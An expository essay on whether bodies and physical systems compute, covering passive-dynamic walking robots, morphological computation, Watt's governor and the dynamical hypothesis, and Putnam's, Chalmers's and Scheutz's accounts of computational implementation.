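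*Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots, from Cornell, Delft and MIT, that walk on level ground using a small source of power instead of a slope. The Cornell robot's program has 68 lines. While the left leg swings forward, all the motors are off, and a latch locks the knee when the leg straightens. When switches under the left foot detect that it is about to land, the program releases a spring that pushes off with the right ankle. A small motor then rewinds the spring, the right knee unlocks, and the legs swap roles. The program never calculates where a leg should be, and it receives only about 20 bits of information per step.

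Honda's humanoid robot Asimo works in the opposite way, with a computer that constantly monitors and controls the angle of every joint. To compare such different machines, engineers divide the energy a walker uses by its weight and the distance it travels:

cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance)

The table's figures for Asimo and people come from *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004), which estimated Asimo's from its weight, speed and battery capacity. The second column counts only the mechanical work done by muscles or motors.

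| Walker | All energy | Mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Asimo | 3.2 | about 1.6 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | no figure |

The Cornell robot used a sixteenth as much energy as Asimo per unit of weight and distance, and about as much as a person. But Asimo can also turn, climb stairs and avoid obstacles. The Cornell robot could only walk forward, and even at its best it succeeded in only about 30 per cent of attempts.

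Collins and colleagues also say in their summary that all three robots use less energy than other powered robots, but the first column does not support this. They explain the two high figures well. The Delft robot runs on compressed gas and wastes most of its energy lowering the pressure, and the MIT robot carries a powerful computer on a light, slow body. Neither loss comes from how the robots walk. The MIT robot is better evidence for a different claim, that a body that can walk without control is easy to control. It learned to walk on flat ground by trial and error in a few minutes, and its learned controller was more stable than any the team could design by hand.

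### What a body can do for a brain

Many roboticists describe such machines as examples of morphological computation. In *Morphological computation and morphological control*, Füchslin, Dzyakanchuk and colleagues loosely define the term as using a system's shape, materials and physical dynamics to make a computation more efficient. Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard define it as the body performing processes that the brain would otherwise have to perform.

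Müller and Hoffmann point out in *What Is Morphological Computation?* that the term could mean either that a good body reduces the computation a task requires or that the body does some of the computation itself. The first can be true without the second. Stabilisers on a child's bicycle mean that the rider doesn't have to balance, but nobody thinks the stabilisers work out how to balance.

Müller and Hoffmann count a body as computing only if someone uses it to solve an abstract problem. The user must encode the problem in the body's physical state, let the body change in a way the user already understands, and read the result as an answer. A passive walker doesn't meet this standard, because its steps carry it down a slope but don't answer any problem. They class it, along with the gecko, as a case where the body makes control easier. A gecko climbs smooth walls because hundreds of tiny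 structures at the tip of each hair on its toes bring the foot into very close contact with the surface. With ordinary feet it would fall off however large its brain was, so the feet can't have taken over a job that the brain could have done.

Other bodies make perception easier. Suppose that a housefly moves in a straight line at speed v, and that an object at distance D lies at an angle φ to its path. The object's image moves across the fly's eye at a rate of

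v sin φ / D

To work out the distance from this rate, the fly's brain would have to correct for sin φ, which is different for each part of the eye. But the light-sensitive cells are closer together towards the front, and the angle between neighbouring cells is proportional to sin φ. If we write that angle as k sin φ, the image passes from one cell to the next in a time of

k sin φ ÷ (v sin φ / D) = kD / v

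The sines cancel, so the fly can use the same motion-detecting circuit everywhere in its eye.

Müller and Hoffmann accept that the fly's eye performs a well-defined transformation that neurons would otherwise have to perform. They don't call it computation in the full sense, because the fly starts with objects in the world rather than an abstract problem. This distinction is hard to defend. If the cells were evenly spaced and a circuit behind them performed the same transformation, most neuroscientists would say that the circuit computed it, yet the fly would have no more of an abstract problem than before. Kersten's claim that a bat's ear computes when it filters echoes rests on a more consistent standard, which applies whether nerve cells or the shape of the ear does the filtering.

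### A soft arm as a computer

The best example of a body that computes comes from reservoir computing. A reservoir computer consists of a complicated system, called the reservoir, and a simple readout, and researchers train only the readout. The reservoir is usually a network of randomly connected artificial neurons, but a bucket of water has also been used.

Kohei Nakajima and colleagues used a soft arm modelled on an octopus's, at first in simulation and later as a real silicone arm in a tank of water. A motor moves the base of the arm according to some input signal, and sensors measure how the arm bends. If x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on are the sensor readings at time t, the output is a weighted sum of them:

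y(t) = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub>(t) + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>(t)

Training changes only the weights. A computer can find them by linear regression, the method statisticians use to fit a straight line to data.

The arm does the difficult part of the computation. Suppose we want the output to be the product of the latest push and the one before it. The readout could not compute this from the input signal alone, because it can only multiply the latest push by a constant. But a soft arm does not bend twice as far when pushed twice as hard, and it is still moving from one push when the next arrives. The sensor readings therefore depend on combinations of recent pushes, and the readout only has to combine them in the right proportions.

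With the right weights, the arm imitated several mathematical systems unrelated to arms, including an equation for an oscillating electrical circuit. Müller and Hoffmann accept this as true computation. A user can also get different functions from the same arm by changing the readout, which gives the arm something like a program.

The arm has a clear disadvantage compared with a Turing machine because its memory fades. On its own, the arm could not do what the parity machine does, because two long streams of 0s and 1s that differ only in their first symbol require opposite answers but would leave the arm in practically the same position. Feeding the output back into the arm makes it more capable, and lets it produce a repeating pattern without any input. Müller and Hoffmann add that soft bodies are slow and noisy, and are needed for other tasks. An octopus, for example, uses its arms to catch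 crabs. Müller and Hoffmann also say that the demonstrations so far are proofs of concept whose practical use remains to be shown.

### Watt's governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the steam governor, which Sloman had cited as an example of online control, to argue that cognition might not be computation at all. The governor has to keep an engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed although the load and the steam pressure vary. Van Gelder first described how a computer might do this:

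1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, return to step 1. If they don't, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve and return to step 1.

James Watt's governor does the job without any of these steps. Its spinning weights are metal balls on two hinged arms, which hang from a vertical spindle that the flywheel turns. The angle of the arms sets the valve. Van Gelder gave this equation for the angle of the arms:

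d<sup>2</sup>θ/dt<sup>2</sup> = (nω)<sup>2</sup> cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gear ratio between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term on the right comes from the spin, which throws the arms outward. The second comes from gravity, which pulls them down, and the third from friction. A separate equation describes how the engine's speed depends on the valve, and therefore on θ. At every moment, θ and ω each affect how fast the other is changing.

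Van Gelder thought that the computational governor's main features belong together. The device represents speed and pressure, operates on these representations in a fixed order, and divides the task among parts that pass results to each other. He thought that Watt's governor has none of these features, and that cognition may be more like it than like the computational governor. He called this the dynamical hypothesis, with the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. By a dynamical system he meant one whose behaviour depends on quantities, such as distances between states and rates of change, so that differential equations describe it better than a program does. He left it to future research to test the hypothesis.

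A governor is not a thinker, so the hypothesis needs examples from psychology. Van Gelder's best one is Scott Kelso's work on people who wag their two index fingers from side to side. At low speeds people can comfortably move the fingers in mirror image or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As they speed up, the parallel movement breaks down and they fall into the mirror movement. Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with a single variable φ, the difference in phase between the fingers, which is 0 for the mirror movement and π for the parallel one:

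dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Both values of φ make the right-hand side zero, so either movement could in principle continue forever. But the parallel movement is stable only while b is greater than a/4, and b falls relative to a as the fingers speed up. Once b is below a/4, small disturbances grow instead of dying out. The mirror movement is stable at every speed, which explains why people who slow down again don't immediately return to the parallel one.

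This explains the switch without any step at which something decides to make it. But wagging fingers is more like walking than like planning a journey. Van Gelder also cited Jerome Busemeyer and Jim Townsend's model of how people choose between risky options, in which preferences rise and fall until one passes a threshold. That model is about thinking, but it updates preferences in small steps by adding and multiplying numbers, so it is harder to see why it counts against computation.

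### Whether the arms represent speed

The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms in Watt's governor does represent the speed of the engine. The angle varies with the speed, and the valve responds to the speed only through the angle. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post, finds Bechtel's reply at least partly convincing, although its author had praised van Gelder's argument years earlier.

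Van Gelder had anticipated the suggestion. He argued that many things vary together without one representing the other, and that we can explain the governor completely without mentioning representation. He also pointed out that the angle matches the speed only once the engine has settled. In that case the left-hand side of his equation and the friction term are both zero, which gives

cos θ = g / (l(nω)<sup>2</sup>)

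For arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and 60 degrees when it turns 60 times. Below about 42 turns a minute, the arms hang straight down whatever the speed. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind, so the same angle can occur at many speeds.

These facts show that the angle represents speed poorly, but it still represents it. Bechtel's description also helps explain faults. If a hinge rusts and the arms stick at 44 degrees, the valve stays where it would be at 50 turns a minute, whatever the engine's actual speed. It is natural to say that the arms now misrepresent the speed. Van Gelder could describe the same fault by increasing r in his equation, but to explain why it is a fault, he would have to add what the arms are for.

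Even if Bechtel is right that the governor represents something, that doesn't show that it computes. The column of mercury in a thermometer represents the temperature, but few people would call it a computer. Computing may not require representation either, since the parity machine follows the same table when its 1s stand for nothing. Van Gelder treated representation and computation as a single question because the classical theory of mind combines them.

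### The agent that catches circles

Randall Beer, who works on simulated nervous systems, looked for a task simple enough to analyse completely but closer to cognition than regulating an engine. In his simulation, an agent moves left and right along the bottom of a two-dimensional space while objects fall towards it one at a time. The agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its network is very small: when Fitzpatrick repeated an early version of the work in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, he used seven sensor neurons, five interconnected neurons in the middle and two that drive the motors. Each sensor responds to how close an object is along one line of sight.

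The activity y of each neuron changes continuously, roughly according to

τ dy/dt = −y + weighted outputs of other neurons + sensor input

where τ determines how slowly the neuron responds. Because activity takes time to fade, the network's state depends on what the agent has just seen as well as on what it sees now.

Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set the connections instead of designing them himself. The algorithm started with random networks, scored each by how close the agent ended up to circles and how far from diamonds, and made slightly altered copies of the best ones. The most successful agent scored close to the maximum. It moves under the falling object, scans it by moving from side to side, and then either stays under it or moves away.

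In 2003 Beer analysed the agent and the falling object as a single dynamical system. For each position of the object relative to the agent, he worked out which way the agent tends to move. Circles and diamonds produce different patterns of movement. As the agent scans, it passes through positions where this difference builds up, until it is either centred under the object or well to one side. Beer also changed circles into diamonds during the fall. The agent avoided the object if the change came early and caught it if the change came late, but there was no single moment of decision. His analysis explains why a search of this agent would not find the separate classifying step that a programmer might have put between seeing the object and acting.

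In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark called the analysis a tour de force, partly because telling circles from diamonds looks like a task that a theorist would have to break down in the traditional way. But the agent has only fourteen neurons, and the object is in front of it almost the whole time. We have no reason yet to expect the method to explain equally clearly how someone thinks about a city they have never visited.

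Other work on the same kind of task makes it harder to use Beer's agent as an argument against representation. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) describes agents with four sensors that had to tell small falling bricks from large ones. It measures how much information an agent's internal states hold about the brick beyond what the sensors currently provide, and finds that this amount increased as the agents evolved. Beer and Paul Williams later used both information theory and dynamical analysis to study evolved agents that sort objects. According to *Counting with Cilia*, they concluded that the two kinds of description are complementary and often agree.

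Müller and Hoffmann mention an experiment that connects Beer's agent with the soft arm, in which Chris Johnson and colleagues replaced the agent's neurons with a simulated network of masses and springs and evolved the network to do the same task. Anyone who says that the neurons compute but the springs don't must find a difference between them other than what they are made of.

### How wide a notion of computation can be

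Van Gelder directed his argument at digital computers. He required a digital computer to have discrete states, go through them one at a time, follow an algorithm that depends only on those states, and allow a systematic interpretation of what it does. He accepted that almost anything can count as a computer in a looser sense, where computing is any process that turns questions into answers. A computationalist who adopts the looser sense can therefore accept the dynamical hypothesis in full.

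In *Rethinking Cognition*, Dodig-Crnkovic (2024) defends a very wide version of computationalism, modeling cognition as "a web of concurrent morphological computations" at physical, chemical and biological levels. On this view, every living thing is cognitive, including a single cell, and the processes that change natural structures are computations relative to some observer. No central program controls the web. Organisms exchange signals, as well as bacteria, viruses and pieces of DNA, which can alter the organism that receives them and keep acting inside it. Hewitt's actors model this more closely than a Turing machine does, because a message can change how an actor handles the next one.

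In her earlier paper on models of computation, Dodig-Crnkovic counts a process as a computation if there is a model of it, such as an algorithm, a network or a physical process, that makes its behaviour definable. This excludes only behaviour that nobody could model in any way. The passive walker qualifies because McGeer wrote down its equations of motion, and a falling stone qualifies because Galileo described its fall mathematically.

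Critics such as Piccinini say that this makes computationalism empty. Dodig-Crnkovic answers that they wrongly equate computation with what a Turing machine does, and that describing nature in terms of information and computation will lead to a deeper understanding of it. The first reply doesn't meet the objection, because we can give up the Turing machine and still want to know which processes don't compute. If every process computes, then stones compute too, and the computational theory of mind no longer identifies anything particular to minds. The second reply is a prediction that could still come true. For example, Joni Dambre and colleagues have defined a measure of how much information processing a dynamical system can do, which lets engineers compare reservoirs. If everything computes to some degree, it is more useful to ask how much a system computes, which for a stone is very little.

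Müller and Hoffmann's notion of computation is much narrower, but it doesn't require digital states. It includes the slide rule and the bombsights of the Second World War, which used the aircraft's height, the wind and other quantities to work out when to release a bomb. It excludes Watt's governor, even though a computer could replace the governor. They say that calling something a computational process is pointless if it means only that the thing is a process.

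Their notion has its own drawback, because whether something computes depends on how someone uses it. An engineer could use the governor's arms to solve equations like van Gelder's by setting the speed of the spindle and reading off the angle. The arms would then be computing, although they would move exactly as they do on an engine. This is acceptable for tools, but for brains we need to know who the user is. Müller and Hoffmann allow that it could be the agent itself. If so, a theory that explains thinking as computation starts with an agent that can already set problems and read answers. The main attraction of Turing's machine table was that it worked without such a reader.

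The stricter account that Kersten takes from Piccinini avoids this difficulty, because a mechanism can meet its three conditions without a user. One condition is that the mechanism's states could exist in different materials. The passive walker fails it because walking needs legs and weight, but the fly's eye and the springs in Beer's task plausibly meet it. The governor is a borderline case. An electronic circuit could turn speed into a valve setting, but Watt's arms also supply the force that moves the valve. A voltage that only represented the arms' angle would not supply that force.

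### What goes with the symbols

Fodor's inner language explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A theory that describes a thinker by continuous quantities and their rates of change does not by itself predict this. A network could have a stable state for the first thought and none for the second, just as Beer's agent can catch circles but not avoid them.

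Horgan and Tienson (1994), in *A nonclassical framework for cognitive science*, suggest that the brain may be able to have systematic thoughts, and even syntax, because it is a dynamical system. This is possible in principle, since a digital computer is a dynamical system too. Its voltages vary continuously, but they settle into one of two ranges so quickly that engineers can ignore the values in between. Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, argues that a full account of cognition needs both kinds of theory, and that the important problem is how structures that process information can form within a complex dynamical system. But if these structures turn out to be symbols, they explain why thought is systematic, and the classical theory was right at that level of description. If they aren't symbols, dynamicists still need to find out what they are.

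It also becomes harder to separate the program from the hardware. As Müller and Hoffmann explain, two machines made of different materials can be in exactly the same digital state, but continuous states can match only approximately. A programmer can copy Asimo's software into a second Asimo and expect the same behaviour. The Cornell robot's 68 lines of code would be useless in Asimo, and they were nearly useless in the Cornell robot until Collins and colleagues found the right feet. They tried several foot shapes and degrees of stiffness, and only one of them led to successful walking. Weights trained for one silicone arm would likewise need retraining for a stiffer arm.

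Dynamical theories are partly independent of hardware. The equation for the two fingers doesn't mention muscles or nerves, and researchers have applied variants of it to different kinds of behaviour. But the equation describes how certain systems behave, and nobody can make an arbitrary body behave that way by loading the equation into it.

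## When a physical system counts as running a computation

Classical computationalists think that a brain and a robot could run the same computation despite their different materials. In 1988 Putnam, who had brought machine-state functionalism into philosophy, went further and offered a proof that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every finite automaton that takes no input. Searle similarly argued in 1990 that someone could interpret the wall behind him as running the word processor WordStar. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* traces an early version of the argument to Ian Hinckfuss, who in the 1970s used the example of a bucket of water in the sun.

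If Putnam and Searle are right, the claim that the mind is a computation is trivial, because it is equally true of a rock. If running the right computation is also enough for having a mind, then rocks have minds and, as Shagrir points out, every brain has all possible minds at once. To avoid these conclusions, computationalists need an account of implementation, the relation that holds when a physical system carries out an abstract computation.

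### Putnam's rock

Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and its table says that A leads to B and B leads to A. Putnam's argument that a rock implements this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07 has five steps:

1. Light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock, so its complete physical state is never exactly the same twice.
2. Divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let s<sub>1</sub> be the set of complete states the rock passes through in the first minute, s<sub>2</sub> the set for the second minute, and so on. No complete state belongs to two of these sets.
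3. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>, s<sub>5</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>, and in state b whenever it is in s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>4</sub> or s<sub>6</sub>.
4. Let a stand for A and b for B. The rock goes through abababa, which stands for ABABABA, as the table requires.
5. The rock's being in a causes it to go into b. Given its complete state at one moment and everything that acts on it afterwards, the laws of physics determine what it does next.

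A different grouping gives a different automaton. We can make the rock a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red by letting minutes 1, 4 and 7 stand for green, 2 and 5 for amber, and 3 and 6 for red.

Putnam accepted that a rock cannot implement an automaton whose inputs and outputs must be of a particular physical kind, because it has nothing like eyes or muscles. But he argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them, however much those automata differ internally. If he is right, functionalism adds nothing to behaviourism, although functionalists claimed to improve on it by accounting for what happens between input and output.

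Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, looks for the mistake in the transitions. He does not rely on the objection that "in s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>, s<sub>5</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>" is not a real state of a rock, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

### What Chalmers requires

Chalmers holds that a transition must be reliable, meaning that if the rock were in a, however it got there, it would have to go into b. Putnam's fifth step doesn't establish this, because it takes as given everything that acts on the rock during the next minute. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither a nor b.

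The system must also have a counterpart for every transition in the table, including those it never goes through. Suppose the table also has transitions from C to D and from D to C. Nothing the rock did between 12:00 and 12:07 stands for C, so the fourth step leaves half the table without a physical counterpart. Putnam has matched one run of the automaton, and many different automata could have produced that run.

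Chalmers then shows that an object needs only two parts to meet both requirements. One works like a clock, passing through a series of positions whatever happens around it. The other works like a dial, staying wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the odd clock positions stand for A and the even ones for B. With the dial at 2, the odd positions stand for C and the even ones for D. Every transition is then reliable, and the unused ones also have counterparts. Since most objects probably contain something like a clock and a dial (a mark on a rock could serve as the dial), Putnam's result still holds with little change.

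Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one possible successor, so the machine goes through a fixed sequence, as a videotape of someone's life does. But the person would have acted differently if circumstances had been different.

When a machine takes input, its next state can depend on what it receives. The parity machine that reads a stream goes to different next states on a 1 and a 0. A clock moves to the same next position in either case, so no grouping of clock positions can implement that machine. Putnam's method of assigning states after observing a single run therefore fails, because the assignment must also hold for inputs the system could have received but didn't.

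There is a way around this too. Suppose a system keeps a list of all the inputs it has received. We let every list with an even number of 1s stand for the even state and every other list stand for the odd state. Whatever input is added next, the new list stands for the correct next state. In the same way, a system with such a list, a dial and the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers imagines one machine that always outputs 0 and another that tests whether each number is prime but also always outputs 0. With a list and a dial, the first machine implements the second. By this standard, two people who behaved alike would also be mentally alike, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

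Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose overall state is a list of substates:

[S<sup>1</sup>, S<sup>2</sup>, …, S<sup>n</sup>]

The automaton's rules give the next value of each part from the current values of the parts and the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if each part occupies a separate region and the rules hold for every combination of values. We can describe a Turing machine this way by treating its control as one part and each square of its tape as another.

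This requirement blocks the grouping in Putnam's third step, which applies to the rock as a whole. Suppose an automaton has three parts, and someone tries to implement it with three regions that each keep a list of the inputs. Each region would behave the same way whatever the other two contained, but the automaton's rules require its behavior to depend on them. To imitate this dependence, each region would have to copy the lists in all three regions at every step and add the new input. The lists would more than triple in length each time, so after 100 steps they would be more than 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, times as long as at the start, which is more than any real object could store. Chalmers admits that such a system is logically possible and that his definition would wrongly accept it. He suggests that a better definition might require a uniform mechanism behind each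 rule.

Chalmers, in *On Implementing a Computation*, also estimates the odds of implementing a complex automaton by chance. If it has 1,000 parts with ten possible values each, it has 10<sup>1000</sup> overall states, and each must lead to the correct one of 10<sup>1000</sup> successors. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states will do this is less than one in (10<sup>1000</sup>)<sup>10<sup>1000</sup></sup>. This estimate takes the set of states as given, whereas Putnam picks his states to fit the automaton. The argument from growing lists is more convincing because it applies however the states are picked.

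The condition about separate regions also seems too strict. An ordinary computer may move a variable's contents from one place in memory to another, so the variable has no region of its own. Chalmers suggests first describing the whole memory system and then showing mathematically how the variable depends on it. Sprevak argues in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that the account is still not general enough and does not block the trivial cases. Miłkowski argues in *Beyond Formal Structure* that no abstract model is sufficient, and that a theory of implementation must also describe the causal structure of the physical mechanism.

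Chalmers's conditions are easier to test on a computer than on a brain. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) follows him in treating computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. It recommends artificial systems as a test bed because researchers can often observe and alter them almost without restriction. They can change one component's value and check whether the others respond as the computation's rules require.

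### Two switches

Scheutz had doubts about this whole approach before he edited his collection. His *Do Walls Compute After All?* challenged Copeland's answer to Searle's wall, and *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (Scheutz 1999) argued that no account that matches physical states to computational states can overcome Putnam's theorem. He came to think the problem lies in the freedom to group physical states. Christopher Moore's 1990 work shows how much that freedom allows, since a single particle bouncing between mirrors can contain a universal Turing machine, with the tape and the rules in the digits of its position.

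As Shagrir explains, *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* (Scheutz, 2001) bases the grouping of physical states on a physical theory chosen in advance. Circuit theory, for example, has categories for voltages and currents but none for "the states this rock was in during minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7". This blocks the third step of Putnam's argument. Shagrir objects that an engineer can choose circuit theory because it suits a purpose, but a functionalist needs a reason to apply one theory to people and another to rocks. The reason can't be that people have minds, since that is what the functionalist wants to explain.

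Scheutz also argues that implementation should rest on bisimulation, in which each system can match the other's every step, rather than on a one-to-one match between states. For example, two push switches can match each other step for step even though they have different numbers of states. The first has two positions, off and on, and each press moves it to the other. The second has four positions, and each press moves it to the next in a cycle. Its lamp is off in positions 1 and 3 and on in 2 and 4.

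| | Two-position switch | Four-position switch |
|---|---|---|
| Start | off | 1 (lamp off) |
| After one press | on | 2 (lamp on) |
| After two presses | off | 3 (lamp off) |
| After three presses | on | 4 (lamp on) |
| After four presses | off | 1 (lamp off) |

Intuitively, both switches implement a simple automaton that alternates between Off and On. But four positions cannot match two states one to one. A bisimulation can relate positions 1 and 3 to Off and positions 2 and 4 to On, because every press then has the same effect on the lamp in both systems.

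Chalmers's definition can also count the four-position switch as implementing the two-state automaton, because it groups physical states into types before matching them one-to-one with the automaton's states. Positions 1 and 3 would form one type, and positions 2 and 4 the other. The example therefore counts only against theories that match individual physical states one-to-one.

Chalmers and Scheutz disagree about the reverse case. Bisimulation is symmetrical, so the two-position switch is also bisimilar to a four-state automaton, and it implements that automaton if bisimulation is enough for implementation. Chalmers would deny that it does, because he requires a different type of physical state for each formal state. Scheutz accepts that his definition does not distinguish such systems. He concludes that causal complexity is different from computational complexity, so the second switch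 has more causal structure than the first but doesn't compute anything more.

Scheutz thinks this does not harm computationalism, but that its consequences for functionalism are unclear. A computationalist can say that the two switches perform the same computation, but a functionalist defines each mental state by its place in a network of causes, and so has to say whether positions 1 and 3 are two states or one.

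Treating bisimilar states as the same state risks turning functionalism back into behaviourism, as Putnam had warned. If we compare only the inputs and outputs of two deterministic systems, they are bisimilar whenever they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. Chalmers's prime-testing machine is then bisimilar to the machine that always outputs 0. Bisimulation is stricter than comparing input and output sequences only when a system can do more than one thing next, as Milner's vending machines could. A functionalist can avoid the problem by requiring some internal events to match too, but then needs to explain why those events matter and others don't.

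### Taking turns on one processor

A single processor can run several processes by switching rapidly between them. Whether it then implements a concurrent computation or only simulates one depends on what two systems must have in common to count as equivalent.

Suppose one process lights a lamp on the left and another lights a lamp on the right. In a concurrent device, each lamp has its own circuit, and the circuits share no clock. A serial computer has to light one lamp before the other.

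| What must match | Does the serial computer implement the two processes? |
|---|---|
| The final result | Yes, because both lamps end up lit. |
| The possible next events at every stage (bisimulation) | Yes, if either lamp can come first. No, if the program always starts with the left one. |
| Which events can happen at the same moment | No, because one lamp always comes first. |

The answer in the second row assumes that we ignore the steps in which the computer switches between processes. It also relies on the interleaving law, under which running two independent actions side by side is the same as doing them in either order. If we accept that law, we have no reason to call the serial computer a mere simulation, provided its schedule allows either order. But anyone who thinks the brain connects "red" with "square" by processing both at the same moment needs the standard in the third row.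 A fast enough serial machine could meet even that standard if the rest of the brain treats events a thousandth of a second apart as simultaneous.

Chalmers instead judges whether a system implements a computation by how its parts depend on each other. He applies this standard to Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following the written rules of a program. Chalmers holds that the marks on the paper implement the program, even though one person makes all the changes, because changing one mark would change later ones as the program requires. But if the program's parts are all supposed to change at the same time, we have to ignore the moments when the person has updated only some of the marks.

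In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, a commentary on Chalmers, Harnad (2012) argues that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but never implement it. If he is right, this applies to concurrent computers as well as serial ones.

### One device, two computations

Chalmers's conditions exclude rocks, but Shagrir shows that they still let one device perform two different computations with the same parts. His device has two inputs and one output, all between 0 and 10 volts. It works as follows:

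- If both inputs are above 5 volts, the output is above 5 volts.
- If both inputs are below 2.5 volts, the output is below 2.5 volts.
- In all other cases, the output is between 2.5 and 5 volts.

If we let 1 mean "above 5 volts", the device is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we let 1 mean "above 2.5 volts", it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

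| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | 1 means above 5 | 1 means above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 8 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Unlike the states of Putnam's rock, this device's states are simple, continuous voltage ranges, and its transitions are reliable for every input. Shagrir describes a second device that is an AND gate on both readings. Four gates that alternate between the two kinds perform AND-AND-AND-AND on the first reading and AND-OR-AND-OR on the second. He argues that an engineer could build very complex automata this way, and that if implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, one object could have two minds.

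Shagrir's construction is less general than he suggests. He also describes a gate that is meant to be XOR (exactly one input is 1) on the 5-volt reading and NAND (the inputs are not both 1) on the 2.5-volt reading, but no gate can be both. If the inputs are 3 and 7 volts, they are 0 and 1 on the 5-volt reading, so the output should be above 5 volts. On the 2.5-volt reading they are both 1, so the output should be below 2.5 volts. No gate can turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 on both readings either, because an input of 4 volts would require two incompatible outputs. AND and OR gates alone are not enough to build a computer, so Shagrir has not shown that the same gates could run two complex minds.

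But his conclusion doesn't depend on these gates, because a computer that runs two programs at once already implements two complex automata. Chalmers accepts this, and says that if each program were sufficient for a mind, we should expect two minds. Shagrir finds that result much harder to accept, and takes it as a reason to doubt that computation is sufficient for a mind.

Scheutz's stricter definition doesn't rule out these cases either. It assigns to each physical system the automaton that captures all its causal structure at the chosen level. For Shagrir's gate, that automaton has three values instead of two, but any system that implements it also implements both AND and OR. Shagrir calls it ad hoc to decide that only the fullest automaton can be a mind, because people would then not have minds if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

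### Schweizer's observer

In *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, Schweizer (2019) accepts that someone can interpret almost any object as running almost any computation. He thinks there is no fact about which interpretations are correct, only about which are useful. A calculator is useful because we can read off answers we didn't already know, while a rock is useless as a computer because we have to work out the computation ourselves before we can match the rock to it.

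Schweizer argues against the causal requirement with a Turing machine that adds one to a number. He writes out its successive tapes in a notebook, starting with two 1s and ending with three. He considers this a physical implementation because each line is correct according to the rules, even though no line causes the next. He compares it to a proof in a logic exam, which he can mark without knowing what happened in the student's brain.

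But the lines do depend on each other through the clerk who writes them. If someone had altered the third line, a careful clerk would have written a different fourth. The clerk and notebook together therefore seem to meet Chalmers's requirement. A printout of the finished page doesn't, but it is more naturally seen as a record of a computation than as another instance of it.

Schweizer also thinks any cut-off for how many unused inputs a device must be able to handle is arbitrary, because no physical device can handle every input that a Turing machine can. A six-digit calculator, for example, cannot add a million to a million. A defender of Chalmers can reply that the calculator has a definite limit, because it fully implements a finite automaton whose table stops at six digits. We describe the calculator as adding because that is a convenient idealisation.

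Schweizer's best argument concerns mistakes. Suppose a device adds correctly in 50,000 tests and then, because of a mechanical fault, gives wrong answers for larger numbers. We could say that it computes addition badly or that it computes some other function perfectly. The device obeys the laws of physics throughout, so those laws don't settle which description is right. A burning computer obeys them too, although it no longer follows the rules of Microsoft Word. Schweizer concludes that the standard of correctness comes from us. This seems right, but it is a claim about what the device should do. The rules its states actually follow don't depend on what its owner wanted.

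Schweizer does not think his view harms a sensible science of the mind. He denies that running a computation could ever be enough for a mind, and holds that a mind would also have to do many complicated things in its surroundings. His view is more damaging to attempts to explain through computation how there can be minds at all, because an observer who interprets things as computers already has a mind. Rescorla (2014), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, takes a position between Schweizer's and Chalmers's. He holds that a system implements a computational model if the model describes it accurately, and that we don't need to reduce this to a general causal formula.

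### Fewer rocks, fewer robots

It is much harder to interpret a rock as a telephone answering machine than as an automaton that alternates between two states, because an answering machine must be able to play different messages if callers leave different ones. Interactive models therefore exclude most trivial implementations. A system can implement an interactive model while receiving no input, provided it could respond if input arrived. Chalmers points out that stimulating the optic nerve or visual cortex of people who are blind, deaf and paralysed would still change their internal states in complicated ways.

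A system's interactions alone don't determine what happens inside it. The machine that always outputs 0 and keeps a list of its inputs has the right exchanges with its surroundings and still passes for a prime tester. Concurrent models can exclude this machine by specifying which processes there are and how each affects the others. But if a theorist uses the interleaving law to replace several processes with one, the model can no longer exclude the machine, because the single process has no separate parts.

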